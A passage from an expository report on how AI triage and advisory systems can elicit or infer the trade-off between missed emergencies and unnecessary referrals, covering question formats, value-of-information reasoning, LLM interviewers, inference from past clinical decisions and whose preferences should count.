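The defaults were much less stable when the prompt changed. When Yamin and colleagues added the probability that the model had reported in another conversation to the decision prompt, the models deferred less and their implied ratios changed substantially, although they had received no new information about costs. Their decisions also became easier to explain, with matches of 85% to 100%. Showing a risk estimate next to the question can evidently change the trade-off, even though a designer might consider it a neutral addition.

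Researchers have also measured models' preferences outside medicine, usually in a different way. Yamin and colleagues contrast their work with that of Mazeika and colleagues (2025), who asked models to choose directly between outcomes, such as a 10% fall in global poverty and receiving a horse. These choices can be used to rank outcomes, but not to determine how sure a model must be of fraud before it blocks a payment. To learn that, a bank would have to examine the model's decisions under uncertainty, as the medical studies did.

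## Asking people for the trade-off

Language models describe their own priorities poorly, so a clinic that cares about the trade-off has to specify it. The clinic can try to infer the trade-off from past decisions, but asking the people concerned is more direct. Most of them will never have put a number on how bad a missed emergency is, so the form of the question matters a lot.

### Four ways to ask

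The table gives a sample question in each of four formats, with invented answers.

| Format | Sample question | Sample answer | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct ratio | How many unnecessary trips to the emergency department would be as bad as one missed emergency? | 10 | 10:1 |
| Break-even probability | Imagine 100 callers who all sound like this one. How many would have to be real emergencies before you would send all 100 in? | 10 | 90/10, or 9:1 |
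| Standard gamble | You can have one unnecessary trip for certain, or take a chance of a missed emergency, with no harm otherwise. What is the largest chance you would take? | 10% | 1/0.10, or 10:1 |
| Paired cases | On Monday the service sent in 12 people who did not need to go and missed nobody. On Tuesday it sent in 2 such people and missed one emergency. Which night went better? | Monday | More than 10:1 |

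The direct ratio needs no conversion, but it makes some disagreements look larger than they are. Answers of 50 and 100 give thresholds of about 2% and 1%, and few patients have a risk between the two, whereas answers of 1 and 2 give thresholds of 50% and 33%. An interviewer should therefore take more care over small ratios than over large ones.

The break-even question asks for the decision threshold directly. If 10 of 100 callers have emergencies, sending in all 100 means 90 unnecessary trips, so someone who is only just willing to do it treats nine unnecessary trips as being as bad as one missed emergency. The main risk is that people instead estimate how many such callers have emergencies, which is a medical question.

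The standard gamble, from von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, measures how bad an outcome is by the risk a person would accept to avoid it. If someone is indifferent between a certain false alarm and a chance $q$ of a missed case, then $C_{FP} = q\,C_{FN}$, and the ratio $C_{FN}/C_{FP}$ is $1/q$. An answer of 10% gives 10:1 here but 9:1 in the break-even format, because the trip in the gamble is certain to be unnecessary, while a trip at the break-even point has a 10% chance of being needed.

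A fuller version of the gamble scores all four outcomes between 0 (death) and 1 (full health). Suppose a person gives 1.00 to being well at home, 0.99 to being well after an unnecessary trip, 0.90 to being ill and treated, and 0.80 to being ill and missed. Missing the illness lowers the score by 0.10 and an unnecessary trip lowers it by 0.01, a ratio of 10:1. If the same person scores the unnecessary trip at 0.98, the ratio halves to 5:1. Few people can consistently tell 0.98 from 0.99, so the method is unreliable when one error is much milder than the other.

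Paired cases are easier to answer, but each answer gives only an upper or lower limit on the ratio. Someone who prefers Monday considers one missed emergency worse than 10 extra trips, so their ratio is above 10:1. A second pair could compare a night with 27 unnecessary trips and no missed emergency to a night with 2 unnecessary trips and one missed emergency. If they prefer the second night, their ratio is between 10:1 and 25:1. For a ratio between 1:1 and 100:1, four well-chosen pairs can narrow the range to a factor of about 1.3 if the person answers consistently.

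Some easier formats do not produce a ratio. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) is about people who have been turned down by an algorithm and want to know what they could change. They sort the possible changes into feasible and unfeasible, rank them by difficulty, or score each one, none of which requires mathematics. A ranking would show that someone thinks a missed emergency is worse than a wasted trip, but not how much worse, so it can't set a threshold.

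The formats can also be used in sequence. In a user study of conversational recommendation, *When and How to Ask* (2026) found that people preferred questions about general attributes while their needs were vague, and questions about concrete items once their preferences were clearer. For triage, this suggests starting with a general question about priorities and then moving to paired cases, although recommending products is much less serious.

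### When the answer is worth the delay

Asking takes time and attention, and sometimes no answer could change the advice. Suppose an unnecessary trip counts as a loss of 1 and a missed emergency as a loss of either 5 or 1, with equal probability, depending on a preference the system does not yet know. For our patient with $p = 0.3$, the expected loss is still 0.7 for sending him in and either 1.5 or 0.3 for keeping him at home, which averages 0.9. If the system does not ask, it should send him in.

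If the advisor asks first, it can send him in when the answer is 5, for a loss of 0.7, and keep him at home when the answer is 1, for a loss of 0.3. The expected loss falls to 0.5. Asking is worthwhile if the trouble and delay add a loss of less than 0.2, a fifth of the loss from an unnecessary trip.

| Probability of an emergency | Best choice without asking | Expected cost without asking | Expected cost after asking | Gain from asking |
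|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Do not send | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 0.20 | Do not send | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | Either | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.30 | Send | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.40 | Send | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | Send | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |

As with the uncertain ratio in Habbema's clot example, the answer matters only when $p$ lies between the two thresholds, here 1/6 and 1/2.

This calculation assumes that an unnecessary trip is equally bad for everybody. If instead a missed emergency always has a harm of 1 and an unnecessary trip has a harm of either 0.2 or 1, the possible ratios are still 5:1 and 1:1. But the expected harm is now 0.42 for sending our patient in now and 0.30 for keeping him at home, so the best choice without asking switches to keeping him at home. The range in which the answer matters stays the same, so that range is a safer guide than the size of the gain.

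People also give wrong or careless answers. In the first version of the example, the gain at $p = 0.3$ falls from 0.20 to 0.08 if the answer is wrong one time in five, and to zero if it is wrong one time in three. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on AI agents that remember their users' preferences, proves a similar result for the simpler case where every mistake carries the same penalty. In that case, an agent should ask when its chance of being wrong without asking exceeds the penalty for asking plus the chance that the answer is wrong. The paper notes that the proof is not evidence about how accurate people's answers are.

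Decision theorists call this gain the *value of information*, an idea that *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) turns it into a procedure for language models. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. For each candidate question, it considers the possible answers and estimates how much they would improve its final choice on average. It asks the best question if that improvement outweighs the burden of asking, and otherwise acts. Across a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, this procedure matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions. One alternative asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a cut-off, regardless of how much a mistake would matter.

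An advisor can do better while asking fewer questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a related method on planning household tasks. The method satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model fine-tuned to ask satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. The method also did better than a system that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased, so a clinic that raises the reasoning effort may get an advisor that consults people less.

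Nguyen-Hien's team also considered users who can correct the assistant after it acts. Under their method, asking these users first often had no benefit. Relying on later correction works for a badly worded answer, but a patient whom the system wrongly kept at home may have no chance to correct it.

Questions also take up a person's attention, and how much they can spare varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) studies several tasks that share one person, so a question about one task leaves less of that person's time for the others. For a nurse supervising twenty conversations, a question worth asking on a quiet night may not be worth asking on a busy one.

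### Questions about facts and questions about values

Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, describe a 41-year-old woman who tells a triage tool about a headache that began yesterday. She does not mention that the pain peaked within seconds, a possible sign of bleeding around the brain, and the tool does not ask. If it asked the factual question "Did it come on suddenly?", her answer would change $p$. The tool could also ask about her values, for example "How would you feel about a night in hospital that will probably turn out to be unnecessary?", and use her answer to change the threshold.

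Sivanathan and colleagues argue that a system should lower its threshold for escalation when the history is sparse, as clinicians do. The advice is sound in practice, but it is easy to adjust twice for the same gap in the history. If nobody has asked about the red flags, something serious is more likely than it would seem from the reassuring history, so $p$ should rise. The harm of missing a bleed has not changed, so the cost ratio should stay the same.

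Models have a poor record of asking for missing facts. *MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) tested them with simulated patients who reveal only their age, sex and main complaint unless the model asks for more. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 never asked unless the prompt offered them the option. When the prompt encouraged questions, accuracy was 11.3% lower than when the models answered straight away. Better methods of estimating the model's confidence before it chose to ask or answer raised accuracy by 22.3%, but accuracy was still lower than when models had the full record.

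Knowing what to ask seems to be a separate skill from solving the problem. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gave models problems with one missing fact and had them pick the question that would supply it. The best models scored over 80% on school mathematics but 40–50% on logic and planning, and they often failed to pick the right question for problems they could solve once they had the fact. The models in both tests date from early 2025 or before, so current ones may do better.

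*QuestBench* leaves out preferences because no single question about them is right for everyone, which also makes questions about values harder to evaluate. A researcher can check whether a question uncovered the sudden onset of a headache, but can check a priority someone states when asked only against that person's other choices.

Yamin and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems must clarify the values behind an action as well as the uncertain facts. The two can be settled at different times. Only the patient can say when the headache started, but a hospital can set its cost ratio months earlier and use it for thousands of patients. If the ratio has to come from the patient, the system should usually ask about the facts first, because the answers may move $p$ outside the range where the ratio matters.

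### Language models as interviewers

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether GPT-4 could learn people's values by talking to each person for up to five minutes. The 388 participants discussed which articles they would like to read, which email addresses a website should accept, or when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. GPT-4 asked open questions, asked yes-or-no questions or made up borderline cases for people to judge, while comparison groups wrote a description of their preferences or labelled ready-made examples. Everyone then judged new cases, and the researchers measured the probability GPT-4 assigned to each person's actual answer.

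The interviews beat people's own written descriptions in 6 of 10 comparisons. Interviews with yes-or-no questions beat them in all three domains, though there were too few participants to be confident about the result for moral reasoning, the domain closest to weighing harms. People generally found being interviewed no more demanding than writing a description, and often less demanding.

Examples help because participants' written descriptions did not always match their judgments of specific cases. One participant wrote that an email address should end in .com or co.uk, then accepted one that ended in .edu. Similarly, a hospital manager who writes "never miss an emergency" may be surprised by how many unnecessary referrals the rule produces.

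*Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* (Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result for financial advice. In the study, 64 people played investors whose preferences were described in a short story. The advisor, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, interviewed each participant for about five minutes, wrote a profile and then discussed four shares, which the participant ranked.

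| Investor profile | Preferences the human expert identified | Preferences the model identified |
|---|---|---|
| Growth-oriented | 78% | 78% |
| Conservative, seeking income | 89% | 82% |
| Risk-taking | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Guessing would score 50%, so the model learned almost nothing about the risk-taking investor. Some participants confused technical terms, such as growth shares and value shares. Others contradicted themselves, and the model sometimes recorded preferences that nobody had expressed.

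Participants made worse decisions when the model made these mistakes. When it had identified more than half of the preferences, their rankings had a correlation of 0.48 with an expert's, compared with 0.11 when the advisor had no profile. After a failed interview the correlation was −0.23, so participants tended to favour the less suitable shares. Participants weren't randomly assigned to good and bad interviews, so part of the difference may come from people who misread the story and would have ranked the shares badly anyway.

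Participants barely noticed the difference between the personalized advisor and the one without a profile, rating them about the same on six of seven questions, including whether the advisor understood their needs. They were also more willing to use an extroverted advisor than a conscientious one, although their rankings agreed less with the expert's after talking to the extroverted one. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of whether an advisor has understood someone's priorities.

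A better test is to show people what the system has concluded. In *From Weights to Words* (2026), participants made 20 choices between pairs of options, and the model then generated a plain-language statement of what each choice suggested about their values. Participants could confirm, adjust or remove each statement. A triage system could similarly display, "You would accept about ten unnecessary trips to avoid one missed emergency," and then test this on a new pair of cases.

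Short interviews also work with people who express their own tastes. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (2025) tested a method that learns a user's preferences from a few choices. Of the 960 online workers who took part, some played a persona and others answered for themselves, and the improvements with simulated users carried over to both groups. However, the choices were about food and images, and none of these experiments asked people how many false alarms they would accept to avoid one missed case.

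### Training models to ask

Models rarely ask partly because developers usually train them on ratings of single replies. A direct answer tends to be rated higher than a question, even when the question would lead to a better result later. In *CollabLLM*, Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025) instead based the reward on simulations of how the conversation might continue after each possible reply, with a user who had a hidden goal. A reply scored higher if the conversation reached the goal and if a second model judged the conversation engaging, and lower if it made the user read and write more.

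They trained Llama 3.1 8B this way for document writing, coding and mathematics. It did 18.5% better on these tasks than the best baselines, which included the same model with an instruction to ask questions. That instruction helped a little but led to needless questions. In a writing test with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time people spent by 10.4%.

*ALFA* (2025) trains models to ask better clinical questions. It tests each model in the *MediQ* consultation without changing the parts that decide when to stop and what to diagnose, so any difference in accuracy must come from the questions.

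Neither method trains a model to ask about the cost of errors. That training would require simulated users with hidden cost ratios and a reward for advice that fits each user's ratio, with a penalty for each question. The simulated users would be the weak point. Li, Tamkin and colleagues found that GPT-4 could imitate people's choices about articles and email addresses well, but not their moral judgements, so a model trained on such users could learn to elicit values that real patients do not have.

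### When the question shapes the answer

All these methods assume that people have a trade-off to report. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published experiments in which people compared pairs of bets. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. The two are worth almost the same on average. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the size of the prize when they set a price. Slovic and others concluded that people often construct a preference in response to the question.

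We can expect the four formats to disagree for the same reason. A question about the number of wasted trips draws attention to the trips, while a pair of cases draws attention to the missed patient. So it makes sense to ask in two formats and keep both answers. If the answers are 5:1 and 20:1, the thresholds are about 17% and 5%, and our patient with a 30% risk should go in either way. If a patient's risk is between the two thresholds, the interviewer can point out the conflict and let the person who gave the answers resolve it.

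Wording can change people's answers a lot, even within one format. Barbara McNeil, Stephen Pauker and colleagues (1982) asked patients, doctors and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. When the researchers gave the results as chances of survival, 18% chose radiation, and when they gave the same results as chances of dying, 44% did. The wording affected doctors too, so consulting professionals doesn't remove the problem. An interviewer can give both versions together, for example "it catches 95 of 100 emergencies and misses 5".

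The first number a person sees can also pull later answers towards it. Varying the order of the questions across people shows how strong this effect is, and asking for an answer before showing the system's estimate helps to avoid it. *From Weights to Words* preselects a level for participants to adjust, which saves them effort but may anchor them. Li, Tamkin and colleagues looked for signs that talking to GPT-4 had changed people's preferences and found none. But they compared groups, so shifts in opposite directions could have cancelled out.

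Tired people give careless answers, and the earlier example shows how quickly errors make a question worthless, so the interviewer should stop once no remaining answer could change the advice. It can save the ratio for next time, with a date and a reminder to confirm it, because preferences change and *CAPTURE* warns that someone may tamper with an agent's memory.

In a real emergency there may be no time for one question. If waiting for the answer does two thirds as much harm in every true emergency as an unnecessary trip would, the delay cancels the whole gain of 0.2 at $p = 0.3$. The remedy is to settle the ratio beforehand, as hospitals do when they adopt stroke and sepsis protocols that allow for false alarms.

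### Whose answer counts

When a patient, a doctor, a hospital and an insurer give different ratios for the same case, averaging their answers does not resolve the disagreement, because the result depends on whether one averages the ratios or the thresholds. Suppose the patient says 20:1 and the insurer 2:1. The average of the two ratios is 11:1, which gives a threshold of 8%. The average of the two thresholds is 19%, which corresponds to 4.25:1. A patient with a 15% risk would go to hospital under the first average and stay at home under the second, and neither method is more neutral.

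It makes more sense to decide who has authority over what. Patients share an emergency department's capacity, so the hospital and its clinicians have a good claim to set a public range for the trade-off, say from 5:1 to 20:1. Within that range the patient can choose, because they bear the risk of a missed emergency. An insurer can argue its case when the hospital sets the range, but it should not be able to change the advice given to an individual, since it would save money by putting someone else at risk.

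The limits also protect against exaggeration. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* assumes that people report their preferences truthfully, because misreporting brings them no systematic advantage. In triage it can bring one, because a patient who wants to be seen quickly may claim a ratio of 100:1. Conversely, a frightened or embarrassed patient may say that he doesn't want to waste anyone's time. He should still hear that he may be having a heart attack, so that he knows the risk if he refuses to go.

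Clinicians need to be able to override the system. Recording the reason for each override lets the hospital tell whether the clinician had new information or disagreed with its priorities. A doctor who notices that the patient looks grey has information about $p$ that the system lacks, and should act on it. But a doctor who overrides the system only because the hospital's ratio seems too cautious is replacing the hospital's value judgement with a personal one. That disagreement should be raised at the next review of the range, because otherwise the advice depends on who is on duty.

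### The financial adviser's duty to ask

The law already requires financial advisers in the European Union to establish a client's priorities before they recommend anything. Under Article 25(2) of the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), firms that give investment advice must obtain information about the client's knowledge and experience, financial situation (including ability to bear losses) and objectives (including risk tolerance). The directive thus separates how much the client can afford to lose, which is a fact, from how much risk the client is willing to take, which is a value.

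Article 54 of the accompanying Delegated Regulation 2017/565 also requires firms to take reasonable steps to make sure that clients are likely to understand the questions and that the information they give is consistent. A firm therefore has to look for contradictory answers like those that misled the model in Takayanagi's study. If the client is a couple or a company, the firm needs a policy on whose answers to collect. Using an automated system does not reduce the firm's responsibility.

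A firm that fails to obtain the required information is not allowed to make a recommendation. Medical triage systems can be given the same duty to ask, but not the same fallback. A client who gets no recommendation usually keeps his existing investments, whereas a patient who gets none may stay at home, as he would have if the system had judged that he did not need care.

### Asking or applying a declared default

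A triage system therefore needs a fallback for when nobody has answered. Yamin and colleagues allow the system either to ask a question or to use a declared safety-first default, but they do not say when to choose each.

In the earlier example, suppose the system defaults to 5:1 when it does not know the patient's ratio. At $p = 0.3$ it sends the patient in, which is the best choice without asking, though asking would reduce the expected loss by 0.2. At $p = 0.2$ it still sends the patient in, with an expected loss of 0.8. Keeping the patient at home would reduce this to 0.6, and asking first would reduce it to 0.5. A hospital may have good reasons to accept the extra loss, such as doubts about the model's probabilities, but it should state them.

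Using the default is clearly better than asking when delay is dangerous, or when every ratio in the permitted range leads to the same advice. Asking is more useful when the case is close, the patient has time and the answer is likely to be reliable.

A system can also do both by immediately giving advice based on the default and saying what would change it. It might tell our patient to go to the emergency department now, explain that it treats a missed emergency as five times as bad as a wasted trip, and ask whether getting there would be unusually hard for him. If he never replies, he still has the cautious advice. The message has to state the ratio, because the investors in Takayanagi's study did not notice when their advisor had misunderstood them.

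## Inferring the trade-off from decisions and context

A clinic cannot always ask people what they want. The patient may be unconscious, or the managers may never have discussed how much worse one kind of error is than another. An AI advisor could instead estimate the intended trade-off from years of records of whom the clinic's doctors sent to hospital, from anything the clinic knows about the patient's life, or from what similar people tend to want. These estimates take little effort, but they rest on assumptions that cannot be tested with the data and that the person receiving the advice usually can't see.

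### What a past decision reveals

A decision tells us something about the cost ratio only if we know how likely the decision-maker thought an emergency was. By the decision rule, keeping a patient at home fits any ratio up to $(1-p)/p$, and sending the patient in fits any ratio above that. Suppose a triage nurse makes these four decisions:

| Probability the nurse had in mind | Decision | Cost ratios that fit |
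|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Keep at home | Below 19:1 |
| 0.15 | Keep at home | Below 5.7:1 |
| 0.25 | Send in | Above 3:1 |
| 0.40 | Keep at home | Below 1.5:1 |

The first decision rules out only very cautious ratios. The second and third together put the ratio between 3:1 and 5.7:1. The fourth conflicts with the third, because a nurse applying one fixed ratio would not send in a patient at 0.25 and keep another at home at 0.40. The nurse may have made a mistake, or the patient may have refused to go.

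Hospital records usually show what the nurse decided but not how likely she thought an emergency was. If she kept a patient at home, she may have thought an emergency very unlikely, or she may have thought it quite likely and not minded much about missing it. Without her probability, her decision is consistent with any trade-off ratio. *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) makes the general point that once we know a person's actual beliefs, ordinary choices are enough to identify what they value.

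Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, worked out how many decisions an observer needs. They assume that the observer knows the probability in each case and looks for the point at which the decisions switch. To estimate the threshold to within $\epsilon$, with at most a $\delta$ chance of failing, it is enough to see

$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{p_c\,\epsilon}$$

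decisions, where $p_c$ measures how densely the cases cluster around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, then $p_c = 1$, and 185 decisions locate the threshold to within 0.02 with 95% confidence. For a threshold of 1/6, that means a ratio between 4.4:1 and 5.8:1. If only a tenth as many cases fall near the threshold, the observer needs 1,845 decisions.

Decisions in clear-cut cases provide no information about how someone weighs competing goals. In Laidlaw and Russell's example, nobody would quarantine a traveller who tested negative on a perfectly accurate test, however they weigh public health against freedom of movement. A hospital can therefore learn more about the trade-offs behind its decisions from a few hundred borderline referrals than from a large archive of clear-cut cases such as heart attacks and sprained ankles.

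The trade-off can also be inferred when the decision-maker uses only some of the available information. Suppose an emergency doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. An observer who knows this can calculate the risk from those two measurements and then look for the switch as before, using the same number of decisions. If the observer doesn't know which measurements the doctor uses, the number of decisions needed grows much faster as the required precision increases, and the proof needs a further technical assumption.

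### Mistakes that look like priorities

Real decision-makers make mistakes that are harder to model. A doctor might apply a 5:1 ratio but believe that every risk is half what it really is. He would then send in only patients whose true risk is above 1/3, so an analyst who has the true risks would infer a ratio of 2:1. If the hospital gives that ratio to an AI advisor with accurate probabilities, the advisor will repeat his underestimates as if they were his values.

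Differences in skill can have the opposite effect. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2019), in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, studied radiologists who decide whether patients have pneumonia. Their model suggests that radiologists consider a missed pneumonia worse than a false alarm, and that the less skilled ones sensibly diagnose it on weaker signs. Suppose that 5% of the scans a skilled radiologist finds slightly suspicious show pneumonia, compared with 20% for an unskilled one, who is worse at telling scans apart. If a missed pneumonia is five times as bad as a false alarm, the skilled radiologist should clear these patients and the unskilled one should diagnose them. Someone who compares only how readily the two diagnose pneumonia will wrongly conclude that their priorities differ. Differences in skill explained 39% of the variation in the radiologists' decisions.

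A doctor's skill is easier to separate from their priorities when the correct diagnosis becomes known whatever the doctor decides. Ribers and Ullrich (2020), in *Machine Predictions and Human Decisions with Variation in Payoffs and Skill*, studied such a case in Denmark, where family doctors must often decide whether to prescribe an antibiotic for a suspected urinary infection several days before the laboratory result arrives. The researchers predicted each result from the patient's records, then estimated how well each clinic diagnosed infections and how much weight it gave to the harm that each prescription does to other people by adding to antibiotic resistance.

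On average, the clinics treated the harm from one prescription as 0.56 times the benefit of curing one patient, with a standard deviation of 0.13 between clinics. If every prescription does this harm, whether or not the patient is infected, an antibiotic is worthwhile only when the probability of infection is above 0.56. The average clinic therefore gave an untreated infection about 0.8 times the weight of an unnecessary prescription. For clinics one standard deviation below and above the average harm value, the corresponding figures were about 1.3 and 0.45.

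The study also simulated two ways to reduce prescriptions by about a quarter. One gave doctors the computer's prediction without changing their priorities, while the other made them care more about resistance but gave them no new information.

| Simulated change | Prescriptions to uninfected patients | Infections treated |
|---|---|---|
| Better information, same priorities | −44.4% | −13.2% |
| Same information, more weight on resistance | −33.4% | −20.0% |

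A health service that mistook poor diagnosis for misplaced priorities would choose the second policy and leave more infections untreated for the same saving.

In many other fields, outcomes are observed for only some decisions. A judge who detains a defendant before trial never learns whether the defendant would have turned up in court. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, proves that this gap can make any pattern of decisions look rational, because the judge may have had private information or the detained defendants may have been far riskier than they appear on paper. Any pattern can also look rational if every characteristic of a defendant might affect the judge's values as well as the judge's predictions.

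An analyst has to assume that some characteristics affect only the prediction. For example, a judge might be biased about a defendant's race, but consider missed hearings only to estimate the risk that the defendant will miss another. New York also assigns defendants to judges almost at random, which limits how risky the detained defendants could have been. Under assumptions like these, Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the city's judges made systematic prediction mistakes between 2008 and 2013. No priorities that satisfy the assumptions, combined with accurate beliefs, can explain these judges' decisions, but a method that fits a ratio will still produce one for them.

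Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe behaviour as the product of two unknowns, what a person wants and how the person turns wants into actions. Even someone who could predict every action perfectly could not separate the two. A doctor who tries to catch emergencies and does it competently behaves exactly like a doctor who tries to miss them but always does the opposite of what would achieve that. Preferring the simpler explanation doesn't help, because the second explanation is almost as short as the first. It only adds two minus signs, one to the doctor's goal and one to how the doctor pursues it.

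This proof applies to inference without assumptions, and nobody has to infer a trade-off that way. Laidlaw and Russell exclude the perverse doctor at the start by assuming that a correct decision is always better than a wrong one, which seems entirely safe. The assumption that a doctor's probabilities are accurate is much less safe, and it affects the inferred ratio more.

One way to check a method is to try it where the answer is known. In *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used the words language models choose to describe, say, a bad cake to estimate how much the models value being informative and being kind. When the prompt told the models which goal to put first, the estimates moved in the expected direction. A hospital could similarly ask its doctors to decide practice cases at a fixed ratio of 5:1 and check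 whether its method recovers that ratio.

### Shortages and habits

An advisor may infer the exact ratio behind past decisions and still end up with one that nobody wants. A hospital's doctors might refer patients whose risk is above 17% on ordinary nights, but only above 33% when every bed is full. On the full nights, an unnecessary admission takes a bed from someone else, so it may have been right to treat a missed case as only twice as bad as an unnecessary admission (a ratio of 2:1). If the hospital then opens a new ward, an advisor trained on the old records will keep rationing beds that are no longer scarce. The records may also include decisions by a doctor who has referred every patient with chest pain since a lawsuit, and by another who rarely refers anyone near the end of a shift.

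The remedy is to estimate ratios separately for different conditions and compare them before using any. Laidlaw and Russell suggest this as a test of fairness, such as comparing a doctor's ratios for insured and uninsured patients. If the ratio is 10:1 for insured patients and 3:1 for uninsured patients, the hospital has a disparity to correct, which pooling the two groups would hide. People therefore have to review the estimated ratios and decide which ones they endorse.

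### What the user has said

Past decisions by doctors reveal little about what a particular patient wants. His own circumstances may reveal more, although they affect the decision in different ways. If our patient with blood in his urine takes a blood thinner, that changes $p$. If he lives alone, two hours from a hospital, a missed emergency would do more harm because help would arrive late. If he looks after a wife who can't be left, an unnecessary trip would do more harm. An advisor that treats all of these as reasons for caution will adjust some of its recommendations in the wrong direction.

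The same circumstances can also be consistent with different values. The man with a dependent wife may want to avoid a wasted trip, or he may want every precaution because she needs him alive.

Kempermann, Macharla Vasu and colleagues, in *Challenges of Evaluating LLM Safety for User Welfare*, tested how much the safety of advice depends on the user's circumstances. They put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and another model rated the answers from 1 to 7 for safety. One question was how to get in shape for a big event. The usual advice about eating less may suit a healthy 27-year-old runner, but it could be dangerous for a 17-year-old who has just finished treatment for anorexia.

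The rating model rated the answers about 5 ("safe") when it had no information about the user. With a profile of a highly vulnerable user, it rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). For users with few vulnerabilities, the ratings stayed the same or rose.

The researchers then added one, three or five facts about the user to the question. The answers for highly vulnerable users improved, but only to just under 4. People also said they would mention most of the relevant facts. On average, the five health facts they said they would be most likely to mention included 4.5 of the five that professionals considered most relevant.

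These results support telling an advisor about the user, but they don't show that models infer priorities from that information. The rating model had a 14-item profile and the advising model had at most five items, so missing information, rather than poor use of it, may explain some of the remaining gap. No experts checked the ratings, and the study used single questions, whereas a real advisor could ask for more information.

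Some evidence suggests that models can recognise which values are at stake in a written dilemma. In *Growth First, Care Second?*, Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o read posts from Reddit advice forums and name the value behind each option. For someone choosing between moving to the city and staying in a small town, it named fulfilment and stability. Two of the researchers checked 800 of these labels, and both accepted 92% of them.

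Naming the two values is much easier than working out how a person weighs them. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts whether the labels were right. When Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o and two other models choose between the options, all three favoured exploration and growth over kindness and connection on every forum. An advisor may therefore correctly identify a conflict between these values but resolve it using its own default preference, and the user may think the advice reflects their wishes.

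### What similar people want

If the user has said little about their priorities, the advisor can fall back on what most people would choose. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, tested how well GPT-5.4's choices match those of most people. They wrote short biographies that differed in income, age at death, hardship at work and many other details, and asked Americans which of two lives they would prefer for themselves. The 2,907 people in the main sample made 29,748 choices. GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs before the survey results were public, so it could not have learned the answers from them.

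The researchers report correlations, which convert roughly into these rates of agreement:

| Compared with a person's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The same person's choice four weeks apart | 74% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 68% |
| GPT-5.4 answering directly | 66% |
| Another person's choice | 61% |

The model predicted a stranger's choice better than another person's choice did, and its accuracy was fairly close to the limit set by people's own inconsistency. After allowing for random answers, the researchers estimate that it identified the majority's preference in 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first.

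But the majority's preference is often a poor guide to an individual's. On average, about 20% of people truly preferred the life that most others rejected, so a model that predicted the majority's preference perfectly would still be wrong for about one person in five.

A model can also predict choices better without getting the trade-off right. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it gave longevity about 45% more weight relative to income than people did, a difference that could be due to chance. With reasoning, it predicted choices slightly better but gave longevity about 127% more weight than people did, a statistically significant difference. An error of that size would turn a cost ratio of 5:1 into about 11:1 and lower the threshold from 17% to 8%. The study doesn't test cost ratios directly, since each biography described a life that had already happened and nobody had to weigh a risk.

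Abdel Haq and colleagues told the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and then added answers to eight questions about attitudes to such things as risk, money and long life. Neither addition meaningfully improved the predictions. This is a reason to be sceptical of an advisor that infers priorities from weaker cues, such as a caller's dialect or spelling. If someone describes symptoms in hesitant English, the advisor should be less sure of $p$ and ask again, but it has no reason to think the caller would mind a missed emergency any less.

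### Predicting a patient's wishes

Medicine has faced this problem for a long time with patients who are too ill to decide. Doctors usually ask a relative what the patient would have wanted. In 2006, David Shalowitz, Elizabeth Garrett-Mayer and David Wendler pooled 16 studies that compared such predictions with patients' own answers about hypothetical treatments. The people who would have decided for the patients, mostly relatives, were right 68% of the time. Those who had already discussed the patient's wishes were no more accurate. (The match with GPT-5.4's 68% is a coincidence, because the tasks were different.)

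Annette Rid and Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" in 2014, a statistical tool that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient wants. The main objection is that this fails to respect the patient's autonomy, because it bases treatment on statistics about other people rather than on the patient's own values and reasons. Nathaniel Sharadin compared the problem in 2018 to one in law, where many people think it wrong to find someone liable merely because most people in his position were guilty.

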